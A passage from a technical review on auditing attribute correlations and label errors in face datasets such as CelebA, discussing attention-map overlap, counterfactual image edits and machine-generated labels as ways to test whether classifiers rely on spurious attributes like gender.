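Automatic methods can speed up the search for errors. In *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022), a manual review found errors in 15 of 100 random CelebA images, often a missing "No Beard" label. Errors were about 4.5 times as common among the 100 images that the paper's method ranked as most suspicious. But the method relies on a classifier trained on the existing labels. If annotators consistently counted stubble as a beard, the classifier may learn to do the same, and the method would then miss these errors.

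An auditor can check one highly ranked pair without correcting the whole dataset by drawing a random sample from each of the four cells of its table, relabelling both attributes, and weighting the results by cell size. This captures errors in one attribute's labels that depend on the other attribute. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that 184 images are enough to estimate one error rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. By the same formula, an estimate within 2 points would take about 4,600. For beards and gender, the auditor could simply check every woman with a beard label.

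Some attributes can't be labelled "yes" or "no" because they are hidden in the image. Wu and colleagues added the value "information not visible" for faces whose mouth is hidden, for example by a microphone. If annotators mark hidden attributes as absent instead, then lipstick, smiles and open mouths will all be marked absent in the same images and will appear associated. This effect is tiny for mouths. Wu and colleagues found 797 such images, or 0.4% of the dataset, which would add only about 0.004 to the MCC of two otherwise unrelated attributes that are each present in half the images. The effect could be larger for necklaces and neckties, which cropping often removes.

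MAAD-Face uses missing values much more widely. Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA and Labeled Faces in the Wild, applied them to 3.3 million other photographs, and left labels undefined when the classifiers were not confident enough. About 20% of the labels are undefined. The three evaluators agreed with 91% of the remaining labels they checked, compared with 85% for CelebA and 72% for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Agreement rose from 89% to 100% for arched eyebrows, from 90% to 98% for heavy makeup, and from 91% to 98% for "No Beard".

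Terhörst and colleagues describe these figures only as indications, since they come from a small sample and reflect three people's opinions. Agreement was also 100% for "Attractive", which hardly shows that those labels are objectively correct. Leaving out uncertain cases probably raises agreement, because the clearest examples remain. It can also change the associations between attributes, for example if the classifier is more confident about arched eyebrows on women. And because the "Arched Eyebrows" labels come mainly from a classifier trained on CelebA, they may contain the same leakage as the original labels.

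## Whether a trained model relies on the correlated attribute

Even if every label is correct, a trained network may not use a correlation in the dataset, or it may rely on something that has no label. If label correlations reliably predicted what a model relies on, an auditor could treat the ranking as a list of the model's likely faults without testing the model. There is fairly good evidence that they predict this on average over many attributes, but much weaker evidence that they do so for any particular pair.

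### Networks trained on deliberately skewed labels

In an early direct test, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018, *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*) trained AlexNet, an older image recognition network, on CelebA faces and on the SUN Attribute database. The SUN database contains 14,000 photographs of scenes with labels such as "foliage" and "man-made".

For each image and attribute, they approximated the network's output as a weighted sum of its first-layer activations and kept only the activations that contributed most. They then calculated the cosine between the weights for two attributes. The cosine is close to 1 if the same parts of the image push both predictions in the same direction, close to −1 if those parts push the predictions in opposite directions, and close to 0 if the predictions depend on different parts.

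The method also needs people to judge which attributes are related. Zhang, Wang and Zhu marked 549 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as black hair and smiling, as unrelated, and another 48 as positively or negatively related. They measured how far the network's cosines for each pair were from the values typical of that pair's category. A large difference suggests that the network represents one attribute using features of the other, or misses a relationship that a person would expect.

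To see how this depends on the labels, the researchers chose ten pairs of attributes in each dataset and removed a share τ of the images on which the two labels differed. At τ = 1, the two labels match in every remaining image. They trained 40 networks on skewed versions of CelebA and 30 on skewed versions of SUN. A stronger skew usually produced a larger departure, though not in proportion. A small skew severely distorted the network's representation for "Heavy Makeup" and "Pointy Nose" but had little effect for "Male" and "Oval Face".

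Part of this contrast may come from how Zhang, Wang and Zhu measured the skew. A pair's odds ratio is the odds of b among images with a, divided by the odds of b among images without a. Removing a share τ of the disagreeing images multiplies this ratio by 1/(1 − τ)², which is about 1.8 when τ is 0.25 and 16 when τ is 0.75. The resulting correlation also depends on the pair's starting correlation. If the attributes were unrelated at first, a τ of 0.25 would give an MCC of about 0.12 for makeup and pointy noses and 0.13 for "Male" and "Oval Face", so their base rates do not explain the difference. But a pair that was already positively correlated would have a higher MCC, and Zhang, Wang and Zhu do not give the starting correlations. Noisy labels are not an obvious explanation either, since "Pointy Nose" and "Oval Face" are both among the less consistent labels in CelebA.

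A network can also predict an attribute accurately by relying on correlated attributes. The error rates for lipstick and double chins were 8.1% and 4.5%, below the average of 11.1%, yet both attributes were among the four with the most distorted representations. In two example faces, covering the mouth or pasting in a different one hardly changed the network's score for lipstick. A test set with the same correlations as the training set would not reveal this problem.

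### Finding failures from the labels or from the network

Zhang, Wang and Zhu also tested which pairs best predict a network's mistakes. Each pair yielded one suspect combination of labels, such as blond men for blond hair and gender. For each of its two labels, they compared the network's accuracy on images with the combination to its accuracy on all images with that label, then averaged the two differences. For blond men, this would mean comparing how well the network recognises blond hair on blond men and on all blond people, and how well it recognises gender in blond men and in all men.

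They made one list of suspect combinations from the label counts and another from the network's cosines. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the combinations at the top of each list.

| Dataset and number of combinations | Ranked from labels | Ranked from the network |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, top 5 | 13.7 | 33.6 |
| CelebA, top 10 | 10.4 | 25.9 |
| CelebA, top 25 | 8.5 | 17.8 |
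| SUN, top 40 | 27.5 | 29.7 |
| SUN, top 50 | 23.7 | 26.9 |

On CelebA, accuracy was 73.8% on the top five combinations from the labels but only 40.2% on the network's top five, which is worse than random guessing. On SUN, accuracy was almost the same for both methods. However, the shortest SUN lists have 40 combinations, so the table does not show whether the network would also have been better at finding the worst five there.

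The comparison is less damaging to label-based audits than it looks, because the label ranking used the entropy of each pair's table, excluding images with neither attribute, instead of an association score. Entropy measures how evenly images are spread over the table's cells. According to the paper, the pairs with the highest entropy came first, which would favour evenly filled tables over skewed ones. Reversing the order would not fix this, because a table can also have low entropy when one attribute is common and the other rare. MCC or nPMI might have done considerably better.

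The network's ranking also used the 597 human judgments about which attributes should be related. An audit that combined association scores with the same judgments would be a fairer comparison. The result shows that a network's internal relationships can point to serious failures, but not how much worse a good label-based ranking would be at finding them.

### Comparing the parts of a face that a model uses

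Serianni and colleagues developed a way to measure reliance without a list of expected relationships. They used Grad-CAM, which produces an attention map by estimating from a network's gradients how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. If a network recognises blond hair partly from female features, its map for blond hair should overlap with its map for gender.

Their score, Attention-IoU, measures this overlap. Each map is first rescaled so that its values add up to 1. For maps p and q, the score is:

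Attention-IoU = Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ [(pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2]²

Here i runs over the regions of the image. The score is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap. Intermediate scores are higher than one might expect. For example, two equal, evenly spread patches that share half their area have a score of 0.67.

They first checked the method on Waterbirds, where they could control the share of birds that appeared on a matching background. As this share rose from 50% to 100%, the average overlap between the network's attention and the bird's outline fell from 0.72 to 0.42, while worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The score therefore tracked a known shortcut well when there was only one and it was in a different part of the image from the bird.

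For CelebA, they trained 20 networks on the high-quality subset and averaged the overlap between each attribute's map and the map for "Male". Overlap generally increased with MCC, ranging from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick, which had the highest MCC with "Male". To detect lipstick, the networks used the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. This fits the earlier finding that replacing the mouth barely changed AlexNet's lipstick score.

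The MCC in this comparison is calculated from the networks' predictions for two attributes, not from the dataset's labels, which can give a different value. For lipstick and "Male", its absolute value is 0.88 in the predictions and 0.789 in the labels analysed by Park and He, although the image sets also differ. Plotting overlap against the MCC of the labels would have tested a label-based ranking more directly.

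Attributes with similar correlations did not always have similar maps:

| Attribute | MCC with "Male" (absolute value) | Overlap with the map for "Male" |
|---|---|---|
| Blond Hair | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Wavy Hair | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Mustache | 0.51 | 0.90 |

If the maps were uniform patches of equal size, the scores would mean that the map for blond hair shares about 56% of its area with the map for "Male", and the map for wavy hair about 48%. The two hair maps differ mainly around the eyes and nose, which are highlighted more for blond hair than for wavy hair.

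Serianni and colleagues then tested whether the label correlation caused the overlap. They trained new networks on equal-sized training sets in which the MCC between each hair attribute and "Male" ranged from −0.5 to −0.1. Weakening the correlation reduced the overlap for wavy hair but not for blond hair. Kendall's τ between correlation strength and overlap, which measures how consistently the two rise and fall together, was 0.785 for wavy hair and 0.007 for blond hair.

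They suggest that blond hair and gender share an unlabelled confounder, and that changing the proportion of blond men would therefore not remove the bias. Alternatively, a network might attend to the eyebrows when classifying someone as blond, because eyebrow colour is related to hair colour. It would then attend to the same region as when it classifies gender, without using gender to classify hair colour. An attention map shows which region a network attends to, but not whether it uses the colour or the shape there.

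This ambiguity can cause false alarms, as it did with eyeglasses. Their overlap with "Male" was 0.86 despite a weak correlation, which might suggest that the networks use glasses to identify men. To check, Serianni and colleagues trained some gender networks only on faces with glasses and others only on faces without. On faces with glasses, these networks focused mostly on the mouth. The original overlap arose because the eye region is useful for both tasks, not because glasses and gender depend on the same features.

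The moustache map overlapped most with the gender map in pictures of women, at 0.94, compared with 0.84 for men with a moustache and 0.82 for men without one. The networks seem to rely partly on a woman's gender to predict that she has no moustache. This is reasonable in CelebA, but it could fail for a woman with a moustache.

Attention maps also depend on how the network was trained. Zhang, Bieri and Günther compared two networks with the same design, one of which was trained with extra weight on the rarer value of each attribute. They measured how much of the attention fell within the part of the face where they expected evidence for the attribute.

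| Prediction | Ordinary training | Training with extra weight on rare values |
|---|---|---|
| Mustache | 42% | 51% |
| No mustache | 0.4% | 57% |
| Blond hair | 33% | 30% |
| Not blond | 1.8% | 22% |

The ordinary network had learned "no moustache" as its default answer. Its maps for such answers were often blank or highlighted the image corners, so two unrelated attributes could appear to overlap just because both were absent. Serianni and colleagues also weighted their training to allow for rare attributes, which should reduce this problem. An auditor who applies their score to an existing classifier cannot assume that its developers did the same.

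This result also gives some support to Zhang, Wang and Zhu's suggestion about directed pairs. They argue that if a network learns an attribute mainly from the images that have it, P(b|a) affects what it learns more than P(b|not a) does. For a rare attribute such as a moustache, the auditor should look at what proportion of people with moustaches are men, rather than at a symmetric score such as MCC. Nobody seems to have tested whether rankings based on this conditional probability predict reliance better than symmetric scores do.

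### Gender and words in 400 million captions

The strongest evidence that label correlations carry over into models comes from much larger datasets. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers have used it to train versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. Girrbach and colleagues used automatic classifiers to assign a perceived gender to nearly 200 million people in the images.

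They then took thousands of words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women, P(female|word). Since every pair includes "female", ranking the words by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by lift.

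They measured bias in CLIP by comparing how closely each word matched pictures of women and of men. For Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, they requested pictures of each role and calculated the share of women in up to 100 that clearly showed one person. They then fitted a straight line to predict the model's bias from the dataset's.

| Model and images used to test it | Correlation | R² |
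|---|---|---|
| CLIP, three sets of images | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.57 to 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

R² is the share of the variation in model bias across words that the line accounts for. Girrbach and colleagues summarise their results as accounting for 60–70% of gender bias. CLIP's bias was most predictable when they measured it with images from LAION. The results were similar for 12 versions of CLIP, but weaker for a second list of words that included more general adjectives. The Stable Diffusion models were trained on parts of a larger, related collection, so the fit for those models depends on the two collections having similar associations.

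An R² of 0.64 still leaves a lot of uncertainty about individual words. The typical error of a prediction is √(1 − 0.64), or 60%, of the spread in model bias across all words. For some words, the dataset leaned towards one gender and the model towards the other. R² also doesn't measure the size of the effect. If a model doubled every skew in its training data, R² would still be 1.

The remaining 30–40% could have several causes. A word can pick up a gender association indirectly, through other words that often appear near it. Training may amplify some skews more than others, and both sets of measurements contain errors. Fitting a curve instead of a straight line improved R² by only one to three percentage points, so nonlinearity explains little of the gap. Girrbach and colleagues measured how well co-occurrence predicts bias, but they did not train new models on altered data, so they could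 not tell how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. Their results for race and ethnicity were inconclusive because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not white.

These findings are compatible with the results for faces. Girrbach and colleagues compared words across the full range from mostly male to mostly female, and Serianni and colleagues also found a clear trend when they compared all 40 attributes. Blond and wavy hair are not a counterexample to that trend, because they were chosen for having almost the same MCC, so the correlation could not explain any difference between them.

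The attributes also differ in how visible they are. Blond hair and glasses can be seen in an image, and a network can recognise them without using gender. No visible feature makes someone a "client" or a "homeowner", so a model can use little except the people and settings that usually accompany the word. Co-occurrence may therefore predict bias better for such words than for parts of a face. By this reasoning, an auditor should worry more about a high-ranking pair in CelebA if one of its attributes is vague, such as "Attractive", than if both are as distinct as glasses and hats.

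### Whether larger models or larger datasets reduce the problem

CLIP and similar models can classify faces without any training on CelebA's labels. A user writes a description of each option, such as "a person with blond hair" and "a person with brown hair", and the model chooses the one that best matches the image. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models this way in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. They measured worst-group accuracy for blond hair in CelebA, where the group with the lowest accuracy is usually blond men. They also used UrbanCars, a set of artificial images in which both the background and a nearby object can mislead a model about the type of car.

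Across the models, worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a rank correlation of 0.57 with the number of training images and 0.48 with the number of parameters. On UrbanCars, the correlation was 0.41 with the number of training images but only 0.05 with the number of parameters.

Larger models are often trained on more or better data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model was better at ordinary object recognition in 25 of 26 comparisons. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was lower in 16 comparisons and higher in 10, with an average change of −0.6 percentage points. Making a model larger does not seem to stop it from making more mistakes on blond men.

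They conclude that careful selection of training images helps more, with gains of up to 25 points over unfiltered data of similar size. But that figure comes from UrbanCars, and the results for CelebA are different:

| Training data | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| CommonCrawl-2.5B, unfiltered | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| DFNDR-2B, filtered | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| CommonPool-1B, unfiltered | 52.7% | 62.0% |
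| DataComp-1B, filtered | 81.1% | 62.0% |

The first two datasets differ by 25 points on UrbanCars and hardly at all on CelebA, while the other two show the reverse pattern. These figures are averages over models with different designs, and the models trained on CommonPool-1B were also much worse at ordinary object recognition, so filtering is not the only possible cause of the differences.

The more important limitation for a pairwise audit is that Sarridis and colleagues did not measure how strongly blond hair and gender were associated in any of the training sets. Their study is evidence that training data matters, but a dataset's size does not indicate its skew. None of these models learned from CelebA's labels either, so the ranking of pairs in CelebA describes the test images, not the training data.

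### Changing one attribute at a time

An experiment can test reliance more directly by changing one attribute in an image and nothing else. If the prediction for another attribute changes, the model must have responded to the edit. Comparing a model's accuracy on different groups cannot establish reliance, because the groups usually differ in several ways.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, did this with artificial faces. They used StyleGAN2, a face generator that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They used people's ratings of 5,000 generated faces to work out which changes to the numbers made a face look, say, older or darker-skinned. The simplest changes affected other attributes too. For example, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. So for each attribute, they chose a change that left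 the predicted values of the others the same.

They then created 1,000 sets of eight matching faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face for every attribute, because the generator did not always produce the intended attributes. After removing unrealistic faces, ambiguous ones and children, they used the remaining 5,335 images to test two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and the other on FairFace, a more balanced dataset.

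On real photographs of members of parliament, both classifiers made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. In the matched faces, changing skin tone had no consistent effect, but women with short hair had higher error rates than women with longer hair. Few of the light-skinned women in the real photographs had short hair, so the comparison by skin tone was partly a comparison by hair length. CelebA does not label hair length, so an audit of its labels could not adjust for it.

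Skin tone may still affect some gender classifiers. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only two research models, and the commercial systems criticised in earlier work may behave differently. They acknowledge that the matched faces still varied in unintended ways, possibly including earrings, which they had not asked people to rate. Even so, the experiment shows how a skewed test set can lead an auditor to blame the wrong attribute.

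*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests the pair of blond hair and gender by editing real CelebA photographs. The researchers gave an image editor written instructions to change features such as facial hair, the jawline and the hairline, so that a man would look like a woman or the reverse. They made 720 edited faces and asked five people to reject the poor ones, which left 230. Five other people judged that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 96.5% of these, and that hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of cases on average.

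An ordinary classifier's prediction of blond hair changed for 10.3% of the 230 edited faces, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. The original selection had equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so the rate for typical CelebA images could be quite different.

Jung and colleagues then edited hair length in a separate set of photographs. They repeated both tests on classifiers with two kinds of additional training. One penalised the classifier for giving different outputs before and after a gender edit. The other trained it to match the average of an ordinary classifier's outputs for the two versions of a face, whichever version it was shown. The last column shows the largest difference between women and men with the same hair colour label in how often the classifier produces a particular output.

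| Training | Answers changed by gender edit | Answers changed by hair-length edit | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
| Penalty for responding to gender edits | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| Copying averaged outputs | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The two edits used different methods, so the higher rate for hair length does not prove that hair length matters more than gender. Comparisons within a column are safer. The penalty almost stopped the classifier from responding to gender edits, but its response to hair length edits increased and the gap between women and men widened slightly. A classifier can therefore pass a test for reliance on gender and still treat men and women very differently.

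Suppose a classifier ignores gender but recognises 95% of blond people with long hair and only 55% of those with short hair. If 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it will recognise 91% of the women and 59% of the men, a gap of 32 points. Jung and colleagues prove a general limit on this gap. Under their assumptions about how the attributes are related, if a classifier does not respond to gender, the gap between women and men cannot be larger than the change that the third attribute (here, hair length) can produce in its answers, which is 40 points in this example.

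Hair length could be the unlabelled confounder that Serianni and colleagues suspected. It correlates with gender and affects judgments of blond hair, and balancing the labels for blond men would not necessarily balance hair length. But their attention maps differed mainly around the eyes and nose, where hair length would not be visible. There may be more than one confounder, or part of that overlap may have a harmless cause such as eyebrow colour.

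### How far edited images can be trusted

An edit test can mislead if the edit changes more than the intended attribute. Jung and colleagues' editor tended to remove makeup when it made a woman look more like a man. They accepted such edits because rejecting them would have ruled out too many images. A prediction could therefore change because of the missing makeup rather than the jawline or facial hair. Such edits would not work in an audit of whether a classifier relies on makeup.

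Other image editors have the same problem. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an editor trained on CelebA that removed makeup but kept long hair when it made a face look male, because makeup correlates more strongly with gender in the dataset. Such an editor brings the dataset's correlations into the test. An older method in the same comparison pasted beards onto women's faces and left visible flaws, and these unnatural images may confuse the classifier for unrelated reasons.

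A simple check is to measure where the picture changed. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) compared 480 pairs of edited photographs and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. Clothing or the background is therefore unlikely to explain a change in a model's answers. The check can't rule out unwanted changes within the face, where most of CelebA's attributes are.

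To test whether an eyebrow classifier relies on heavy makeup, an auditor could add makeup to the lips, cheeks and eyelids in photographs while leaving every pixel of the eyebrows unchanged. If the classifier then predicted "arched" more often, it would be relying on makeup. The auditor should use photographs of women, since almost no man in CelebA has heavy makeup and the classifier may react unpredictably to one who does. A second set of edits, such as a slight change in the background colour, would show how often predictions change after any alteration. The difference between the rates of change for the two sets of edits is a better measure of reliance than the rate for makeup alone.

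## Audits that use machine-made labels

A ranking includes only attributes that somebody chose to label, so a ranking of CelebA's pairs omits hair length. Someone would have to go through all 202,599 images again to add that label by hand. Several research groups have instead taken attributes from text, such as existing captions, a model's description of each image, or a language model's suggestions. Most of their methods use a vision-language model, which can describe an image, answer questions about it, or score how well it matches a text.

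### Phrases from existing captions

*Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* (Zhang, Fryer and colleagues, 2025) presents Common-Sense Bias Discovery, a method that finds attributes in captions. For faces, it uses CelebA-Dialog, which adds captions to CelebA's images. Each caption describes bangs, eyeglasses, beard, smile and age. The captions also reveal gender through words such as "he" or "the lady". *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) searched the captions for such words and identified a gender for all but 40 images.

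Take the caption "The man has a short beard and no eyeglasses". The method works like this:

1. A language program extracts the noun phrases "the man", "a short beard" and "no eyeglasses".
2. A text encoder turns each phrase into 512 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A clustering program merges similar phrases, such as "the man" and "this gentleman", as long as no two phrases in a cluster are more than a set distance apart.
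4. Each cluster becomes an attribute. An image has the attribute if its caption contains any phrase in the cluster.
5. The program computes the MCC of every pair of clusters and lists the strongest pairs, and a person picks out the spurious ones.

The 2024 version of *Common Sense Bias Modeling for Classification Tasks* lists 40 pairs for CelebA, including these:

| Pair | MCC |
|---|---|
| "beard", "man" | 0.450 |
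| "mustache", "man" | 0.448 |
| "beard", "woman" | −0.399 |
| "mustache", "woman" | −0.394 |
| "teeth visible", "no smile" | −0.335 |
| "eyeglasses", "man" | 0.069 |

The value for beards and men is fairly close to the 0.52 from CelebA's labels, but the value for moustaches is far too high. Only about 4% of CelebA's faces have the "Mustache" label, so its MCC with "Male" would be at most about 0.24 even if all those faces were men's. The value for women, −0.394, has the same problem, because it would require at least 10% of the captions to mention a moustache, even if none of those captions described a woman.

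Many of these captions may mention a moustache only to say that the man doesn't have one. One of the paper's example captions describes a teenager with "no mustache at all", while those for women don't mention facial hair. Caption writers may also have used "mustache" for other kinds of facial hair. In either case, the cluster shows whose facial hair the writers mentioned rather than who has a moustache.

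The clustering distance also affects the results. The MCC of "eyeglasses" and "man" rises from 0.061 at the smallest distance in the main test to 0.175 at the largest, partly because sunglasses join the eyeglasses cluster. At a much larger distance, men and women merge into a single "people" cluster and the link disappears.

Zhang, Fryer and colleagues compared 20 caption-based attributes with human labels for COCO's everyday scenes. The correlation was 0.545 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.94) for which images had each attribute and 0.781 (0.42 to 1.0) for how strongly the attributes were associated. They conclude that the method is more reliable for a whole dataset than for individual images, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this. Errors that depend on gender, as the moustache errors seem to, also would not cancel out in a larger dataset.

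The method revealed a serious failure in a classifier. Captions written by a vision-language model linked receding hairlines with grey hair, and a classifier for receding hairlines was only 18.6% accurate on its worst group. Reweighting the training images raised this to 33.7%. However, CelebA already labels both attributes, so a ranking based on its existing labels could have included this pair. The same is true of every CelebA pair in these accuracy tests, since measuring accuracy by group requires labels.

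### Keywords from each image

Most image datasets have no captions. Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, use a vision-language model to list keywords for each image, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses". The dataset must already divide the images into classes, such as "young" and "old". A keyword a is a candidate bias for class c if it makes the class more likely:

P(c|a) > P(c)

Among the keywords that pass, the method selects the one with the highest mutual information:

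MI(c; a) = H(c) − H(c|a)

H(c) is the entropy of c, which measures the uncertainty about whether an image belongs to the class. H(c|a) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the image has the keyword. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

In CelebA's labels, beards and baldness both predict "Male" almost perfectly, so both easily pass the first condition for that class. The second step would choose beards. Knowing whether a face has a beard removes about 0.24 of the 0.98 bits of entropy in "Male", but knowing whether it is bald removes only about 0.03, because so few faces are bald.

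Seo and colleagues tested the two conditions separately and together on BFFHQ, a face dataset built so that young faces are mostly or entirely women's and old faces mostly or entirely men's. The first condition alone selected "snacks" for young faces and "brazil" for old ones, presumably because these keywords were rare and happened to occur in only one class. Mutual information alone selected "man" for both classes. With two classes, it always selects the same keyword for both, because a keyword that reduces uncertainty about one class reduces it equally about the other. Together, the conditions selected "woman" for young faces and "man" for old ones.

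This is an easy test, because at least 95% of the training images followed the planted correlation. The next keywords for young faces were "hair" and "dress". Most people in portraits have hair, so the model probably listed "hair" only when it was noticeable. Like "mustache" in the captions, this keyword may partly measure what the model tends to mention.

In a less artificial test on web photographs, the method selected "male" for doctors and "female" for nurses. Seo and colleagues then used an image editor to add counterexamples to the training data. In a CelebA sample where smiling was strongly correlated with being female and young, this raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 63.4%.

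### What a model ranks first

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, audit a model rather than a dataset. They give a model such as CLIP a query, for example "person", and rank a set of images by how well the model thinks they match it. A second model writes a caption for every image, and a language model extracts "entities" of up to two words, such as "black shirt". The score for an entity e is:

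Δ(e) = share of the top k images with e − share of all images with e

This is the same subtraction as in Huang and colleagues' score, but it uses the best-matching images instead of the easiest ones. Parent and colleagues resample the images 1,000 times and report shifts of at least five percentage points whose 95% interval excludes zero.

For the query "person" on FairFace, the model AIMv2 favoured some groups of people. The entity "Asian woman" was 18.7 percentage points more common among its top images than in the whole dataset, while "Asian man" was 16.9 points more common and "smiling" 12.3. The researchers repeated the query on a second face dataset, UTKFace, and compared 15 model-entity pairs. In 14 of them, the shift had the same direction as on FairFace, though not always a similar size. One CLIP model's shift for "shirt" fell from 6.1 points to 0.4.

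In another test, half of a set of television photographs were turned grey to plant a bias. A CLIP model's top 20 images for the query "expensive" included no grey ones, and the method identified "black-and-white" as the entity with the largest shift.

Another test used 16 entities per query to predict which images were in the model's top 5%. The average AUC was 0.93. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen top image gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen other image, so guessing would give 0.5. The entities therefore capture much of what the ranking depends on, but they are not necessarily spurious, because an entity that legitimately belongs to the query, such as a necklace for "jewelry", could help the prediction just as much.

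### Attributes suggested by a language model

A language model can suggest attributes without seeing any images. In *GELDA* (Kabra, Lewis and Balakrishnan, 2023), a user describes the type of image, for example "a headshot photo of a person". GPT-3.5 then suggests ten categories, such as hair colour, and five attributes for each. An object detector labels attributes that are objects, and an image-text matching model labels the rest. The user gets a count of how often each attribute occurs and can compare it with existing class labels. In a bird dataset, for instance, water birds appeared more often against coasts and wetlands.

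On CelebA's own attributes, the matching model had an average AUC of 0.74 and the object detector 0.71. Kabra and colleagues conclude that the method is not accurate enough to replace human annotators and warn that its errors may be particularly harmful for faces. The matching model also assigns at most one attribute per category, which creates spurious negative associations. If it assigned each of five attributes in a category to a fifth of the images, any two of those attributes would have an MCC of −0.25, even if many images really had both.

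*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D'Incà and colleagues, 2025) needs only a classifier and a written description of its task. A language model suggests attributes that might affect accuracy, lists possible values for each, and writes a caption for every combination of a value and a class. The method then retrieves 20 images per caption from the web or a large image collection and runs the classifier on them. Each value's score is the classifier's accuracy on images with that value minus its average accuracy on images with the attribute's other values. For a classifier that detects high cheekbones, the score was high for smiling faces and low for angry ones.

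To check Classifier-to-Bias, Guimard and colleagues used CelebA's labels to find attributes whose presence changed a face classifier's accuracy by more than five percentage points. The method found 12.3% of these biases with images from the web and 10.8% with images from the collection. Bias-to-Text, an earlier method that looks for keywords in misclassified images, found 4.5%.

These low figures partly reflect a strict rule for matching the suggested attributes with CelebA's names, but the errors in direction are harder to explain that way. With web images, Classifier-to-Bias found another 6.9% of the biases but got their direction wrong. This means that for more than a third of the biases it found, it misidentified which group the classifier worked better for. For a common classifier of everyday objects, it got the direction wrong slightly more often than right (8.5% against 7.8%).

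The main problem is probably retrieval. The method assumes that each image shows what its caption describes. When the researchers searched CelebA for combinations of two attributes, only a little over 40% of the images had both, even among the best matches. If a search for smiling people with high cheekbones returns someone without high cheekbones, a correct answer from the classifier counts as a mistake.

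### How often machine labels are wrong

*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues, 2026) compares three small open vision-language models with human labels for 67 attributes in 8,000 photographs. The models rarely missed an attribute that a person had marked as present, but they marked many as present that the person had not. For five attributes, the researchers checked 50 photographs where all three models marked the attribute as present and the human label was "absent". The table shows four of the five. The "gender" attribute records whether a person's gender is visible, not which gender it is.

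| Attribute | Photographs with this disagreement | Models right, of 50 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Age group | 523 | 64% |
| Gender | 382 | 18% |
| Hair colour | 395 | 22% |
| Partly visible face | 1,819 | 40% |

People had often overlooked age, while the models often assigned a gender or hair colour to statues, drawings and dolls. The three models agreed with one another in all these cases, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. Combining several models is a common safeguard, but it can remove only errors that one model makes, not errors that they share. Girrbach and colleagues used a consensus for their web images because one model's labels may contain its own spurious correlations. *RAIGen* (2026), which looks for rare attributes in generated images, combines two models for a similar reason.

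The accuracy of machine-made labels depends heavily on the attribute. *S²COPE* (2026) generates descriptions for medical photographs of skin, where coloured calibration patches tend to appear beside harmless moles. Without being told about the patches, it produced descriptions such as "green circular patch". Filtering by these descriptions found 83.4% of the images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it selected contained one. But a coloured patch is much easier to recognise than an arched eyebrow, and *S²COPE* used existing patch labels to choose which descriptions to filter by.

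Attributes that are hidden or do not apply are harder for models to label. In *Zero-Shot Product Attribute Labeling with Vision-Language Models* (Shukla and Sonalkar, 2026), models labelling fashion photographs averaged an F1 score of 70.8% when an attribute could be determined, but only 34.1% at recognising when it could not. If a scarf covers someone's chin, a model with this weakness might guess from the person's gender whether they have a beard.

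Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) compared labels from four commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with human labels for 15 types of facial attribute on 2,000 images. They treated the human labels as correct, so a model lost points for disagreeing with a human label even when that label was wrong. Only 500 of the images were photographs, and the rest were paintings, cartoons and sketches.

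### Associations that the labeller adds

Machine-made labels with a low error rate can still distort the ranking. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which studies generated pictures of objects, one of the researchers checked 1,040 machine-made labels and agreed with 92.3% of them. Suppose a model labelled heavy makeup in CelebA with the same accuracy, but all its errors were on women without heavy makeup. It would label about 39% of these women as wearing it, and the MCC between heavy makeup and being female would rise from 0.67 to 0.79.

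Such errors would also affect the measured correlation between makeup and arched eyebrows. If the two were unrelated among women, gender alone would give them an MCC of 0.28 with accurate labels and 0.32 with these errors. If the model labelled every woman as wearing makeup, the MCC would be 0.41, because the makeup label would then match the female label. Looking only at women would not solve the problem if the model also used arched eyebrows as a sign of makeup.

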